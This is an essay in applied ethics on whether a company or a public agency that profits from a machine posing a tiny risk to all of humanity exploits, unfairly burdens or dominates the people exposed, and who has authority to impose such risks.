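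| Domination for enrichment | Yes, if the firm uses its power over the village to get cheap permission | Only if the firm uses power over her to get her money | Doubtful, because the firm has power over her but may extract nothing |
| Unfair gain with awareness | Yes, if the terms are unfair and the firm knows or should know that they wrong him | Only if the price is unfair and the firm knows or should know that it wrongs her | Doubtful, because the firm may know that it wrongs her without gaining from her |

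One can condemn the firm's treatment of the villager on any of the five accounts, but the accounts require different evidence, such as what a richer village would have charged or who made this one poor.

The firm gains nothing from the customer being in danger, though taking her money while putting her life at risk sounds like exploitation. It would earn exactly as much from her if she moved a hundred miles away and ordered by post. Giving up the fertiliser would not make her safer, since the plant would run without her custom. If the price is fair, her complaint about the danger is the same as her neighbour's.

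Most of the eight billion people exposed to the electricity machine have no dealings with the company that runs it. Whether the company exploits the people it exposes therefore depends largely on whether it can exploit bystanders.

### The objection that the firm does not use the bystander

Exploiting people means gaining from them, so they must contribute something to the gain, such as labour, money or permission. The bystander contributes nothing. The plant would earn just as much without her, as the reckless factory would if its neighbours vanished. If she affects the firm's profits at all, she probably reduces them slightly, because she might complain to a newspaper. The firm certainly disregards her, and Thomson's subway cases suggest that disregarding people may be as bad as using them, but disregard is a different wrong from exploitation.

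The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry borrows an example from Joel Feinberg, in which a driver in dense fog follows the tail lights of the car in front. The driver gains by using the other car and makes no one worse off. In the plant case, by contrast, the firm endangers the bystander without using her.

The charge of exploitation does not fail merely because the danger is a side effect. Ferguson's shopkeeping firm underpaid its staff as a side effect, but it gained by keeping money it owed them. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, makes a similar distinction for third parties. When a deal between two people damages someone else, the damage may make the deal wrong, but that wrong has nothing to do with unfairness between the two traders.

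If any gain from wronging a person counted as unfair, and therefore as exploitation, the charge of exploitation could not explain why profit made the wrong worse. It would follow automatically from the fact that the firm had wronged the bystander and profited. A burglar would also exploit every householder he robs, and a driver speeding to a meeting would exploit every pedestrian he endangers. The older Stanford entry allows for something like this broad definition, since it mentions benefits that are unfair because it is wrong to benefit from harming someone at all.

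### The puritans and the idlers

A looser link between the firm's gain and the bystander's loss might be enough. John Roemer proposed one that requires no dealings between individuals. Roughly, one group exploits another if the second would be better off withdrawing from society with its share of the assets, and the first would then be worse off. The people around the plant might well count as exploited by this test. They would be better off in a society of their own, with an equal share of the wealth and no plant, and the firm's owners would be poorer.

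The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a story by Jon Elster that shows what is wrong with this test. Two groups have equal numbers and equal assets, and they never trade. The puritans work long hours and produce a great deal, but their religion motivates them only while they can see the idlers, whom they believe to be damned. The idlers work short hours because the puritans' way of life disgusts them, and they wrongly attribute that way of life to long hours rather than religion. The idlers would work more and be better off without the puritans, who would lose their zeal and be worse off without the idlers. The puritans therefore pass the test for exploiting the idlers, although they do nothing to them.

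Roemer also required the exploiting group to dominate the other, which would exclude the puritans, but he admitted that he had no clear account of dominance. The puritans need the idlers to be there, so they gain from them more directly than the firm gains from the bystander. If even that gain is not exploitation, it is not enough that the firm's profit and the bystander's danger come from the same plant. Anyone who claims that the firm exploits her must show that it takes advantage of its power over her.

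### Profiting from powerlessness

The objection relies on the fact that the firm would make the same profit if the bystander did not exist. The best reply is that the firm would make less if she could charge it for the risk, and that it keeps the difference only because she cannot claim it.

Across many people, the difference can exceed the whole profit. Suppose the owners of the electricity machine expect to make $5 billion over its working life. If each of eight billion people could charge $1 for the one-in-a-million risk, the company would owe $8 billion and have no reason to build the machine. A right to refuse the risk could stop the project without any payment. The business is profitable only because most people can neither charge for the risk nor refuse it.

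Vrousalis's pit case helps to explain why this looks like exploitation. One person is vulnerable to another, in the relevant sense, if they need something that only the other can provide, and the other is free to withhold it. The bystander needs safety from the gas, only the firm can provide it, and the law lets the firm refuse. Villagers below a volcano may be in just as much danger, but they aren't vulnerable to anyone in this sense, because nobody can stop an eruption.

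A simpler case also supports the reply. Suppose a firm dumps waste on a field because it knows the owner cannot afford a lawyer. It would save as much money if the field had no owner, so it does not gain from her existence. Yet it has surely taken advantage of her poverty. It also seems to wrong her more than a firm that carelessly dumped the same waste there, though part of the difference is that it acted deliberately.

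How the exposed became powerless may matter too. Gilabert, in *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity*, argues that the exploitation of workers is worse when the exploiters created the imbalance of power. By the same reasoning, a firm that lobbied for a law to stop its neighbours suing would be more blameworthy than one that found the law already in place.

However, the reply as it stands has the odd implication that a baker exploits pedestrians. His delivery van also saves money because they cannot charge for the risk it imposes on them. We need to know when the exposed *ought* to be able to charge or refuse. Hansson's requirement of an equitable system of risk-taking suggests an answer. Pedestrians get bread from vans and can drive through other people's streets, whereas the bystander may get nothing from the plant and endanger nobody in return.

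A right to refuse would also create a new imbalance. If the company needed everyone's consent, the last person to agree could demand most of the profit, as the water-seller can demand almost anything from the hiker. A right to a fair payment would avoid this, but it would not let people refuse, and many would rather be able to veto a risk to everyone's life than receive a small payment.

Even with these limits, the bystander has a real complaint, because the firm's profit includes money it would have had to pay her, or spend on her safety, if the law had protected her properly. The firm does not extract anything from her as the water-seller does from the hiker, because it would not need her permission if she weren't there. Some people will therefore prefer to say that it exploits her *situation* rather than her. Either way, its gain depends on her inability to object.

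### Whether a state profits in the same way

Much the same complaint applies to a public agency. Foreigners exposed to its machine cannot refuse the risk or charge for it. If they could, the agency would face almost the same $8 billion bill, and its citizens would pay more for electricity or receive less of the surplus.

The agency could exploit people even if, as its defenders might say, it serves the public and makes no profit for owners, because the gains from exploitation can go to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hospitals or their patients may gain when medical interns work long hours for low pay. The encyclopedia also discusses American women who became schoolteachers because the legal and medical professions would not admit them. Society benefited from having so many highly qualified teachers, so the discrimination may have been exploitative, even if nobody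 intended that. The idea that states take part in exploitation is not new. The nineteenth-century French writers Charles Comte and Jean-Baptiste Say thought that unproductive classes used government to plunder productive ones through taxes, tariffs and monopolies.

Vrousalis defines exploitation as domination for self-enrichment. This definition applies to groups as well as individuals, and a country that gets cheap power by endangering foreigners is enriching itself. If the agency's machine brought no gain to anyone, the agency would not be an exploiter, but it might still dominate the people it endangered. On this account, exploitation is wrong because it is domination, so the main complaint would remain without the enrichment.

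The agency has a better defence against the charge that it exploits its own citizens, who receive the surplus and can vote the government out. But if its country has 80 million people, they are only one per cent of those exposed. A company that shared its surplus with everyone on Earth would have a better defence against the charge of exploiting the other 99 per cent than an agency that shared it only with its citizens.

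### The non-worseness claim

The water-seller has a well-known defence that a company may be tempted to use too. Suppose the seller had every right to stay at home that day. If the seller had done so, the hiker would have died, so it is hard to see how selling her water, even at a shocking price, could be worse.

The general principle, which philosophers call the non-worseness claim, holds that dealing with someone cannot be worse than not dealing with them if one has a right not to deal with them, the deal benefits both sides, both consent, and it has no bad effects on anyone else. The claim has some force in real cases. Ferguson's 2013 thesis quotes an account of a Nicaraguan factory that paid its workers thirty to forty cents an hour, less than one per cent of the retail price of the jeans they sewed. Yet garment workers there could earn nearly twice the national income per head of about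 $470 a year. If foreign firms may stay out of Nicaragua, it is puzzling how hiring people on terms they prefer to their alternatives could be worse.

Most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim. Even those who accept it need not excuse the exploiter, because they can conclude instead that people who stay at home and ignore the victims of a disaster are more to blame than we had thought. The thesis also points out that one of two wrong acts can be less bad than the other, so selling could be better than staying away and still be wrong. A deal that beats no deal may also be less fair than another the stronger party could have offered. In an illustration by Gilabert, an exploitative bargain gives the stronger party 7 and the weaker party 3, while no bargain gives them 3 and 2, but the stronger party could have offered a bargain that gave them 6 and 4.

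Even if the claim is true, it does not apply to risks imposed without consent. The bystander has not agreed to anything and gets no benefit, and the danger to her is a bad effect on others, which the claim excludes. The firm has a right not to deal with her, but this counts against it, because she would choose to be left alone. The hiker dies if the water-seller stays at home, whereas the bystander is safe from the gas if the firm leaves her alone. A company might argue that cheap electricity benefits everyone, including people who never buy it. That would satisfy the condition about benefit, but the claim also requires consent.

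Ferguson argues in a 2024 article that valid consent can make even an unfair deal permissible. This claim applies more plausibly to the villager's deal, though it cannot excuse the danger to people in the town. Ferguson had an old smartwatch worth about $75 and thought of selling it to a neighbour for $20, but gave it away instead. If the owner may sell the watch at a fair price and may also give it away, it seems the owner may also agree to a price in between. Likewise, a villager who understands the danger and is free to refuse it may be able to settle for $50 a year.

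But consent is not valid if it results from deceit or from a threat to do something impermissible. Suppose the firm says that it will build the plant whether or not the villagers sign, and that those who don't sign will get nothing. Villagers would sign because refusing would leave them, like the bystander, in the same danger with no money. If the firm has no right to endanger people who have not agreed, its statement is such a threat, and the signatures do not make the deal permissible.

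## Keeping the gains from a risk that others bear

Whoever benefits from a danger should also bear its burden. The electricity machine makes its owners richer, while strangers bear much of the burden and many of them get nothing in return. This complaint is simpler than the charge of exploitation, which is awkward to make when the company has made no bargain with the people it endangers.

Carrying the burden must mean spending money to reduce the danger or paying the other people who face it. Sharing the danger isn't enough, because the owners of this machine already do that.

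### Risks that run in one direction

The best-known account of unfair danger between strangers does not consider benefits. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that a victim has a right to compensation when the injury comes from a non-reciprocal risk, meaning one greater in degree and different in kind from any risk the victim imposes in return. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who do not endanger the pilot, so they have a claim if the plane falls on them. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other compensation for a collision unless one of them flew badly.

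Whether a risk is reciprocal depends on the risks the neighbours create. Most households have pets, children or friends who create some danger for the people next door, and these dangers roughly cancel out. Someone who brings an unruly horse into the city creates more danger than the neighbours do. A reservoir that could flood a neighbour's coal mine is a non-reciprocal risk, but in textile country, where mills and dams are common, the risk would be reciprocal because the neighbours' reservoirs would threaten its owner too.

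The rule rests on a right to equal security, which Fletcher models on John Rawls's first principle of justice. Everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. A person who suffers from an additional risk has lost some of that security, and compensation substitutes for it. Fletcher does not conclude that the victim may stop the activity, because society may often need to distribute risks unequally.

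Both electricity machines impose non-reciprocal risks, because a fisherman in Peru does nothing that could kill the company's directors or the agency's officials. If two countries each ran such a machine, they would endanger each other equally and neither would have a claim against the other, but a third country without a machine would have a claim against both. Fletcher holds that neither the usefulness of the risk nor the attitude of the person who creates it affects the victim's right. On this account the owners' gain is irrelevant, and the company and the agency owe strangers the same.

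Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral rationale for Fletcher's principle and argues that two considerations override it: how far either party could have avoided the risk, and how the activity's benefits are distributed.

Two cases suggest why it might matter who benefits from a risk. In the first, a plane flies low over a village every day in the dry season to put out forest fires that would otherwise destroy it. The villagers pose no danger to the pilot in return, but the pilot does not seem to treat them unfairly. In the second, the plane flies the same route with the same chance of crashing, but it carries sightseers. The risk is still one-sided, but the villagers have a much better complaint. A defender of Fletcher could say that a villager whom the plane injures should receive compensation in either case. But it would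 seem right for the village to pay in the first case and for the sightseers or their airline to pay in the second, only because different people benefit.

### Cleaning up one's own mess

In *Global environment and international inequality*, Henry Shue defends the link between benefit and burden, starting from the rule that children should clean up their own messes. Someone who makes a mess while pursuing a benefit, and leaves others to clean it up, burdens them without their consent. By gaining in a way that harms them, he also widens the inequality between them. Shue concludes that they may demand that he take on extra burdens in future, at least equal to the unfair advantage he took. He argues that if one group could create problems and expect another to deal with them, the members of the second group would in effect be servants of the first.

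Shue applies this to rich countries that industrialised by burning fossil fuels. Shue accepts that ignorance of the greenhouse effect is a reason not to punish the early factory owners, but argues that people are commonly responsible for damage they could not foresee. A founder who honestly believed the machine was harmless could therefore still owe something to the people it endangered.

Rich countries also argue that everybody has gained from industry, for example through new medicines. Shue answers that poor countries have mostly had to pay for those benefits, so they owe nothing more for them. The company might similarly say that cheap electricity helps people everywhere, and Shue would answer that its customers pay for their electricity. But people usually buy things that are worth more to them than the price. A customer who pays $300 for electricity worth $480 to her is $180 better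 off, and that gain should count. A person who buys nothing has no such gain to weigh against the danger.

In a 1981 essay, "Exporting Hazards", Shue discussed manufacturers that move dangerous processes to poor countries with weaker safety rules. He denied that a firm's duty to keep its costs down entitles it to inflict harm. Castleman (2016), in *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, writes that many reports in the 1970s described toxic hazards at foreign subsidiaries that were no longer tolerated in the companies' home countries. After the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal, India, leading corporations announced that they applied the same standards of protection everywhere.

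The export of hazards is a clearer case than the machine, because the same decision produces both the gain and the danger. Suppose a firm installs a $5 million filter in its factory at home but not in its factory abroad. The $5 million it saves becomes profit for the owners or lower prices for customers, while people near the foreign factory breathe what the filter would have caught. Even if those people need the jobs, that does not justify leaving out the filter unless the factory could not operate with it.

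### The price of a one-in-a-million risk

To measure the burden on the people exposed, we need to compare a danger with a sum of money. American regulators do this with the value of a statistical life, which Waisman (2026) explains in *At Risk with No Benefit*. Suppose labour market studies show that people will pay an average of $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Among 100,000 of them we would expect one death, and together they would pay $10 million to prevent it, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Few people would accept $10 million to die, but the figure is a price for small risks, and at that price a one-in-a-million risk costs $10. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.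 At the 2025 value, the same risk costs $14.20.

Waisman thinks regulators should not use this method when a firm endangers people who gain nothing from it. His examples include subsistence fishers who eat shellfish contaminated by a meat-processing plant, and people in other countries endangered by methane from an American landfill. When a product endangers its buyers, it makes some sense to ask how much safety they would buy, because they get the product and tend to pay for making it safer through its price. The fishers get no meat from the plant, and the cost of cleaning up the river would not fall on them.

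Suppose a regulation would cost $12 million and save one statistical life. Standard cost-benefit analysis rejects it, because the life counts for only $10 million. Waisman objects that the method doesn't accurately measure the effect on people's overall well-being. Even if it did, he argues, it would take too little account of who bears the risks and costs and who benefits. He doesn't conclude that such risks are always wrong. Like Hansson, he thinks they are best justified by a social practice of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the people it endangers.

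Dropping the price on lives does not by itself help those people. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency has stopped calculating the monetary value of the deaths and illnesses that its clean-air rules prevent by reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency considered past estimates too uncertain, which is a different objection from Waisman's. If a regulator still counts the cost of a filter in dollars but puts no dollar value on lives, it can easily end up giving those lives less weight.

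### Eight billion people at ten dollars each

At a round $10 per person, the machine's risk to eight billion people costs $80 billion. Suppose the project yields $200 billion before we subtract that cost. Consider three ways of dividing the yield.

In arrangement A, a company runs the machine. Its 10 million owners keep $20 billion, and one billion customers gain $180 billion from cheap electricity. In arrangement B, a state runs it and gives the whole $200 billion to its 340 million citizens. In arrangement C, everyone on Earth gets an equal share, which is $25.

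| Arrangement | Who gains | Gain per person after subtracting the $10 risk | Who gets nothing | Risk without payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Company | 10 million owners and 1 billion customers | $1,990 for an owner, $170 for a customer | About 7 billion people | About $70 billion |
| B. State | 340 million citizens | About $578 | About 7.66 billion people | $76.6 billion |
| C. Equal shares | 8 billion people | $15 | Nobody | None |

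Each arrangement produces the same net gain of $120 billion, but under the benefit-and-burden principle C is preferable and both A and B are wrong, because A and B each leave most of humanity $10 worse off. If anything, the state does slightly worse, since it leaves more people with nothing. Using the current official figure of $14.20 changes the amounts but not the ranking. About $99 billion of the risk in A is then uncompensated, and each person in C is $10.80 better off.

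A private company could still treat everyone fairly by this standard. In A, it could charge each customer about $70 more and use the money to pay $10 to each of the seven billion people who otherwise get nothing. The customers would still be about $100 ahead, the owners would keep their whole profit, and nobody would be worse off. The state in B could do the same with money from its citizens.

Someone might still object to A because a few people gain a lot from it. Each owner gets $2,000, more than three times the $588 a citizen gets in B. But most of the people who gain in A are customers, and the average beneficiary in A gets about $198. If a large gap between those who gain and those who get nothing makes the danger more unfair, it is not clear that the company creates the worse gap.

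The gap itself is also probably not what the exposed should complain about. If the owners burned their $20 billion, the gap would shrink, but no one outside the company would be better off. If they shared it among the seven billion people who get nothing, each would receive almost $3. Those people have reason to want that money, but it isn't obvious why they should want the owners simply to lose it.

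This suggests that keeping the gains could aggravate the wrong, even though profit is not what makes endangering strangers wrong. A hobbyist who builds an identical machine just for fun surely wrongs them at least as much as the company does. But the company has money it could use to pay them or make the machine safer, and it decides to keep that money. Similarly, a driver who injures a pedestrian and then buys a boat instead of paying the hospital bill does something worse than a driver who has no money. The same holds for a government that cuts its citizens' taxes instead of paying the foreigners it endangers, and even for a company that gives its whole surplus to hospitals in its own country, because it owes that money to other people.

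The principle can also work against the people exposed to the risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argues that people who forbid a merely risky act to make themselves safer must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. If the public stops an epileptic from driving, for example, it should help with the cost of getting around without a car. A ban on the machine would make everyone safer, so perhaps everyone should share the cost of the ban. Poor households with no other source of power would have the strongest claim to compensation. The owners would have a weaker claim, because they would lose only an unusual chance to get rich by endangering everyone.

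### How much of the value innovators keep

In A the owners keep a tenth of the yield, but most innovators probably keep much less. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, the economist William Nordhaus (2005) estimated the profits that American businesses make by capturing the returns from their innovations. He concluded that these profits were only a tiny fraction of what technological advances were worth to society. In a version from the previous year, covering 1948 to 2001, he put the share at about 2.2 per cent. Most of the rest went to consumers.

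At 2.2 per cent, the owners of the machine would keep $4.4 billion of the $200 billion. Divided among the people who get nothing, that would be about 63 cents each, against a burden of $10 each. Anyone who thinks the beneficiaries should pay for the danger must therefore expect most of the money to come from the customers, who did not choose the danger and may never have thought about it.

Nordhaus's estimate supports the company's case only to the extent that its customers are also the people exposed to the risk. A low price would compensate nearly everyone for the risk if the whole world bought the electricity, but if only one billion people buy it, the price makes no difference to the other seven billion. The estimate is also an average over a whole economy, in which competitors eventually copy most inventions. A company that alone controlled a dangerous technology might keep a far larger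 share of the value it created.

### Spending the gains on safety

The discussion so far has treated the burden of risk as a monetary loss that a payment could cancel. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating argues that avoiding serious physical harm has priority over providing benefits. Death and disability damage people's ability to pursue their aims, whatever those are, whereas a benefit usually helps only people whose aims it fits. Superb hand-eye coordination, for example, is indispensable to a tennis champion but of little use to a law professor. Keating therefore thinks that only some gains are important enough to justify a significant risk of devastating injury.

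He also objects to treating society like one person weighing harms against benefits. A person who takes a dangerous job for higher pay gets both the danger and the money. When a risk devastates some people's lives while others profit from it, nobody is in that position. He argues that we must be able to justify the rules for such risks to the potential victims as well as to the potential beneficiaries.

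Keating distinguishes three standards of precaution in American regulation. The cost-benefit standard requires a precaution only if it is worth more than it costs. The feasibility standard requires firms to reduce significant risks as far as they can without endangering the activity itself. The safe-level standard permits no significant risk, whatever the cost.

Suppose that a safeguard would cut the machine's one-in-a-million risk by a tenth and cost $12 billion. It would prevent 800 expected deaths, a benefit of $8 billion at $10 million per death, so it fails the cost-benefit standard. The feasibility standard requires it if the risk counts as significant, because a project that yields $200 billion could easily absorb the expense. The safe-level standard might rule out the machine altogether.

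If the feasibility standard is right, much of what A's owners and B's citizens receive is money that the operator should have spent on safety. The case is then like the exported hazard on a larger scale, with a missing safeguard instead of a missing filter. The people exposed to the risk also have a stronger complaint than that they weren't paid $10, since most would presumably rather have the safeguard than a small cheque. But the standard applies to any operator with money to spare, and the agency may be just as reluctant to spend it on safety.

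### Where the sums stop working

The $10 price comes from people considering a small danger to themselves, and it might not apply to a danger of killing everyone. A mother who would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million risk to her own life might want far more if the same event would also kill her children and everyone else she knows. Adding up eight billion separate prices leaves out that concern, and it leaves out people who would have been born later. The $80 billion total is therefore probably too low, although nobody knows by how much. If the true cost were more than $200 billion, even arrangement C would leave people worse off on average, and dividing the yield equally could not make the machine fair.

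In the talk *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk*, James (2015) suggested that systematically imposing a risk of something like ecological calamity or financial collapse can be wrong in itself, even if no harm follows and nobody in particular is to blame. He also suggested that society has a collective duty of care, and that this arguably rules out deciding such matters only by adding up costs and benefits.

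Compensation also works differently when everyone dies together. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, a farmer who never flies and who loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Ten million people live under the flight paths as Jeb does, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an injury. We should therefore expect about ten injuries, and at least one is almost certain. Even at $10 a head, the passengers could raise a fund of $100 million, which would give each of the ten victims $10 million.

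A fund for the electricity machine's victims would never pay out, because a failure would leave nobody to compensate. A lesser disaster would leave survivors, but there would not be enough money for their claims. At $10 million per death, a catastrophe that killed one billion people would create claims of $10 quadrillion, far more than any company or government could pay, even if it had promised to. Fletcher's idea that compensation can stand in for security therefore fails for the risks where losing security matters most.

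Endörfer writes about contractualism, the theory associated with Scanlon that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. Some contractualists judge a risk from the position people are in before any harm occurs, so Jeb can complain only about a one-in-a-million chance of injury. Endörfer objects that this view is callous, because it cannot explain why Jeb should receive compensation for the arm he lost. Other contractualists judge the risk from the position of the person who will foreseeably suffer the harm, and give that person's complaint its full weight. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it.

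By that test, nobody's death from the machine is foreseeable, because there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone dies. Endörfer allows that the second approach may discount a complaint in such cases. Strangely, the complaint against an airline that is almost certain to injure a few farmers would then keep its full strength, while the complaint against a machine that would probably harm nobody but might kill everyone would be faint. A rule that worked only by compensating victims would have the opposite effect. Yunmeng Cai, whose view Endörfer discusses, would permit a risk only with a guarantee that compensation will reasonably reduce the harm its victims suffer. No operator of the machine, public or private, could guarantee that.

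The remaining possibility, as in C, is to pay everyone in advance. Nozick asks whether we should allow people to cross others' boundaries if they pay enough to leave the victims no worse off. One of his objections is that the person who crosses the boundary would keep the whole gain from the exchange. If the operator paid each of the eight billion people exactly $10, they would be no better off than without the machine, and the operator could keep the remaining $120 billion. If people were free to refuse, they would ask for more than $10.

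In C everybody gets $25, which is more than the $10 price, but nobody has agreed to the risk. The $10 is an average, and among eight billion people there must be many who would not take the risk for $25, or for any sum. They would be exposed to it anyway, and an equal share of the proceeds would not answer their complaint that nobody asked them.

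## Who may decide to expose others

The complaint that nobody asked them is about the decision itself, whatever anyone gains from it. A company that paid everyone $25 would still have decided, by itself, that eight billion people should face a chance of death. The argument from authority turns this complaint into a case against private operators:

1. Nobody may impose a risk on everyone except through a decision made in everyone's name.
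2. A public body can make such a decision and a company cannot.
3. So a company that imposes a risk on everyone commits a further wrong, which a public body would not commit.

If the electricity machine is not worth its risk, running it is wrong no matter who decides, and deciding without authority makes it worse. If the machine is worth its risk, the lack of authority may be the only thing wrong with running it, in which case it is not strictly an aggravating factor.

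### Acting for people and acting in their name

Anyone, including a company, can act for other people's benefit. The legal scholars Dorfman and Harel argue in *Reclaiming the Public* that only public institutions can act in people's name. Decisions made in people's name must reflect their perspectives, or at least be consistent with them, and people must be able to regard those decisions as their own and take responsibility for them. They think freedom depends on this. Even if I choose my own job and friends, I remain unfree if others make my community's laws for me, however kindly.

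*Inherently Public Goods* (2024), a book chapter, argues that private bodies cannot provide certain goods even in principle. Its main examples are criminal punishment and war. Punishment condemns the wrongdoer, and the condemnation has to come from the community. Someone who privately locked a murderer in a cell identical to a prison's for the same number of years would inflict the same suffering without expressing any public judgment.

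Electricity is the same whoever generates it, but deciding to make a whole population live with a chance of extinction looks more like deciding to go to war, because it stakes the lives of people who object and cannot opt out. Dorfman and Harel limit their claim to wars that serve a state's own interests, such as self-defence, and allow that others might fight a war to stop atrocities abroad, since that aim belongs to no particular state. A company bringing cheap power to the world's poor has a weaker claim to this exception, because its machine endangers people who were safe from it, while a humanitarian army rescues people who are already in danger.

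The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli reaches a similar conclusion from Kant. One person's private judgment, however wise, cannot settle another's rights, so people need a state that settles them through a will that all citizens share. A state that hands such decisions to private bodies brings back the subjection it existed to end. Cordelli (2024) gives the example of philanthropy in *The Privatized State*, a reply to critics of her book of the same name. A donor only adds to the options of the people he helps, yet their plans come to depend on his private discretion. Having ten donors to choose from might help them escape abuse, but they would still depend on private discretion. By the same reasoning, the people exposed to the machine would have no more say if ten companies competed to run it.

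Cordelli's theory is about decisions that change people's rights and duties, and a company does not make law by switching on a machine. But it acts as if it were entitled to decide what danger strangers will live with. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) quotes a later formulation of Oberdiek's that fits this well. Oberdiek says that someone who wrongfully imposes a risk mistakenly presumes that another person's authority over their own life is his to use.

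Cordelli also thinks officials can lose their authority by acting for the wrong reasons. Suppose lawmakers have a mandate to pass a law that will create 1,000 jobs. Wealthy donors promise them future benefits for passing a law that happens to be exactly what the mandate requires. The lawmakers pass it only because of the promise, the jobs appear, and the donors break their promise. The citizens have the law they asked for and nobody has received a bribe, but Cordelli holds that the lawmakers carried out the donors' will.

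Motives therefore matter here in a way they did not when we compared the greedy founder with the kind one. A founder's greed does not change what the machine does to anyone, but a legislature's reasons may determine whose decision it was. If Cordelli is right, an agency that approves the machine to please a supplier has no more authority than a company. Since nobody can inspect officials' minds, she would rely on institutions that make public reasoning more likely, such as secure tenure and limits on campaign money.

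### Consent that nobody can collect

The obvious way to get authority over someone's safety is to ask them. Doctors do this when they obtain informed consent from a patient who understands a treatment and is free to refuse it. But Hansson has argued that applying this model to large projects leads to a dilemma. If every refusal counts, each person has a veto and no large project can go ahead, but if some refusals do not count, the people who refused have not consented.

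The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* describes the first outcome as a "society of stalemates". A stalemate over the machine is practically certain, because even if each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, we should expect 8,000 refusals.

Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to in an ideal situation. According to the encyclopedia entry, it is doubtful that this has made risks easier to judge, because the answer depends on the same disputed values. Hypothetical agreement is also a poor answer to someone who objects that she was never asked.

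Another limitation of consent is that it usually comes late. A company that has already designed its machine can ask people to accept or reject it, but by then it may be more useful to ask whether wind farms would have done the job. Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, argues that the people affected by a risky decision should take part in making it, because reasonable people differ about risk. Suppose we can give everyone two gold coins, or give half of them a lottery ticket with an equal chance of winning eight coins or owing four. The ticket is worth two coins on average, but someone who dreads debt has good reason to prefer the coins, and a planner who looks only at averages will miss this.

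Where participation is impracticable, Jonker would require decision-makers to be cautious about losses to the most vulnerable. The requirements of participation and caution apply to both firms and development agencies.

The usual substitute for everyone's consent is collective consent, in which a community decides by a procedure open to all its members and the decision binds those who lose the vote. The outvoted have not agreed to the danger, so this is not informed consent, but their position still differs from that of people whom a company ignores. Cordelli argues that if the minority has good reason to accept the procedure, it has a reason to comply that does not depend on the majority's will.

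Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, doubts that a government can act in its citizens' name at all. If a friend studies my tastes and buys me a present, the friend still buys it *for* me, and I haven't made the choice unless the present is exactly what I would have chosen. A government has to please millions of people who want different things. Dorfman and Harel answer that a government need only be representative enough overall, and that people who disagree about a decision may agree about how to reach it. Volokh replies that the more they relax the standard, the less plausible it is that the citizens made the decision.

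I think rough representation is good enough for most laws, partly because the losers can try again. People who lose a vote on a tax can keep campaigning to repeal it, but people who lose a vote on the machine can campaign to switch it off only until it fails. A bare majority therefore seems a weaker basis for risking everyone's life than for setting a tax.

### Unchecked power over other people's safety

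We can make much of the same complaint without saying who speaks for whom. In 2018, people in Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing there and slashed their tyres. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his wife complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to be part of the test.

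Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the company dominated these residents, meaning that it had unchecked power over them. They draw on the republican idea of freedom that Philip Pettit developed, in which a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could do so whenever he liked without penalty. Likewise, someone can dominate people by controlling what dangers they face, even if the dangers never harm them. The argument can therefore apply to the machine, even though it will probably harm nobody.

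Such cases combine a difference in power, one side's dependence on the other, and no control over how the stronger side uses its power. Dependence is slight when leaving is easy. A swimmer relies on a coach not to push her too hard, but she can find another coach. Dependence is much greater with a machine that could kill everyone on Earth, because nobody can get out of its reach.

Domination, unlike exploitation, can occur without anyone profiting, so a company could not end it by giving away its surplus. The company is also not always the only one at fault. Maheshwari and Nyholm note that self-driving car firms moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter safety rules, and that residents had no say in Arizona's decision to allow the tests.

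Domination also comes in degrees, depending partly on how effective the safeguards are. Independent inspectors who could shut down the machine would reduce the operator's power, and so would a court that heard complaints before anything went wrong. These checks could work on a company or an agency, so a closely inspected company might well dominate people less than an agency that inspected itself.

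### Profit and authority can come apart

The second premise of the argument from authority equates "public" with "authorised". We can test this by keeping the machine the same and varying who runs it and who had a say in the decision.

| Who runs the machine | Private profit | Say for the home country's citizens | Say for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private utility with a licence from the legislature | Yes | Yes, through the legislature | None |
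| Charity without a licence | No | None | None |
| Dictator's agency | Perhaps | None | None |
| Secret programme in a democracy | No | Only through the few officials who know | None |
| Open programme in a democracy | No | Yes, through elections and the legislature | None |

The licensed utility is the hardest case for the second premise. If the legislature has debated the machine, set its safety margins and kept the power to switch it off, the company is carrying out a decision that the citizens' representatives made. Dorfman and Harel would object that a contractor has a right to use any discretion the contract leaves it, even against the public interest, while an official has only a mandate that the public can withdraw. Volokh answers that the contract can remove most of this discretion. The government can insist on a right to intervene and to cancel without paying damages, and some firm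 will accept these terms if the price is high enough.

Dorfman and Harel agree that private employees could in principle count as public officials, but they call this "fantastic" because the firm would have to abandon its private purposes. That seems wrong to me, because a firm that accepts strict control in return for money is pursuing profit in the ordinary way. Dorfman and Harel also accept as public some agencies that politicians cannot direct, such as independent election commissions. Volokh points out that a government can replace a contractor when the contract ends, but must change the law to overrule an independent agency.

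Volokh also criticizes the Israeli Supreme Court's 2009 decision to strike down a law allowing private prisons. The court held that the firms' economic motives made private imprisonment a violation of human rights even if prisoners were treated the same as in public prisons. Volokh objects that the court compared an ideal of the public sector with a stereotype of the private one.

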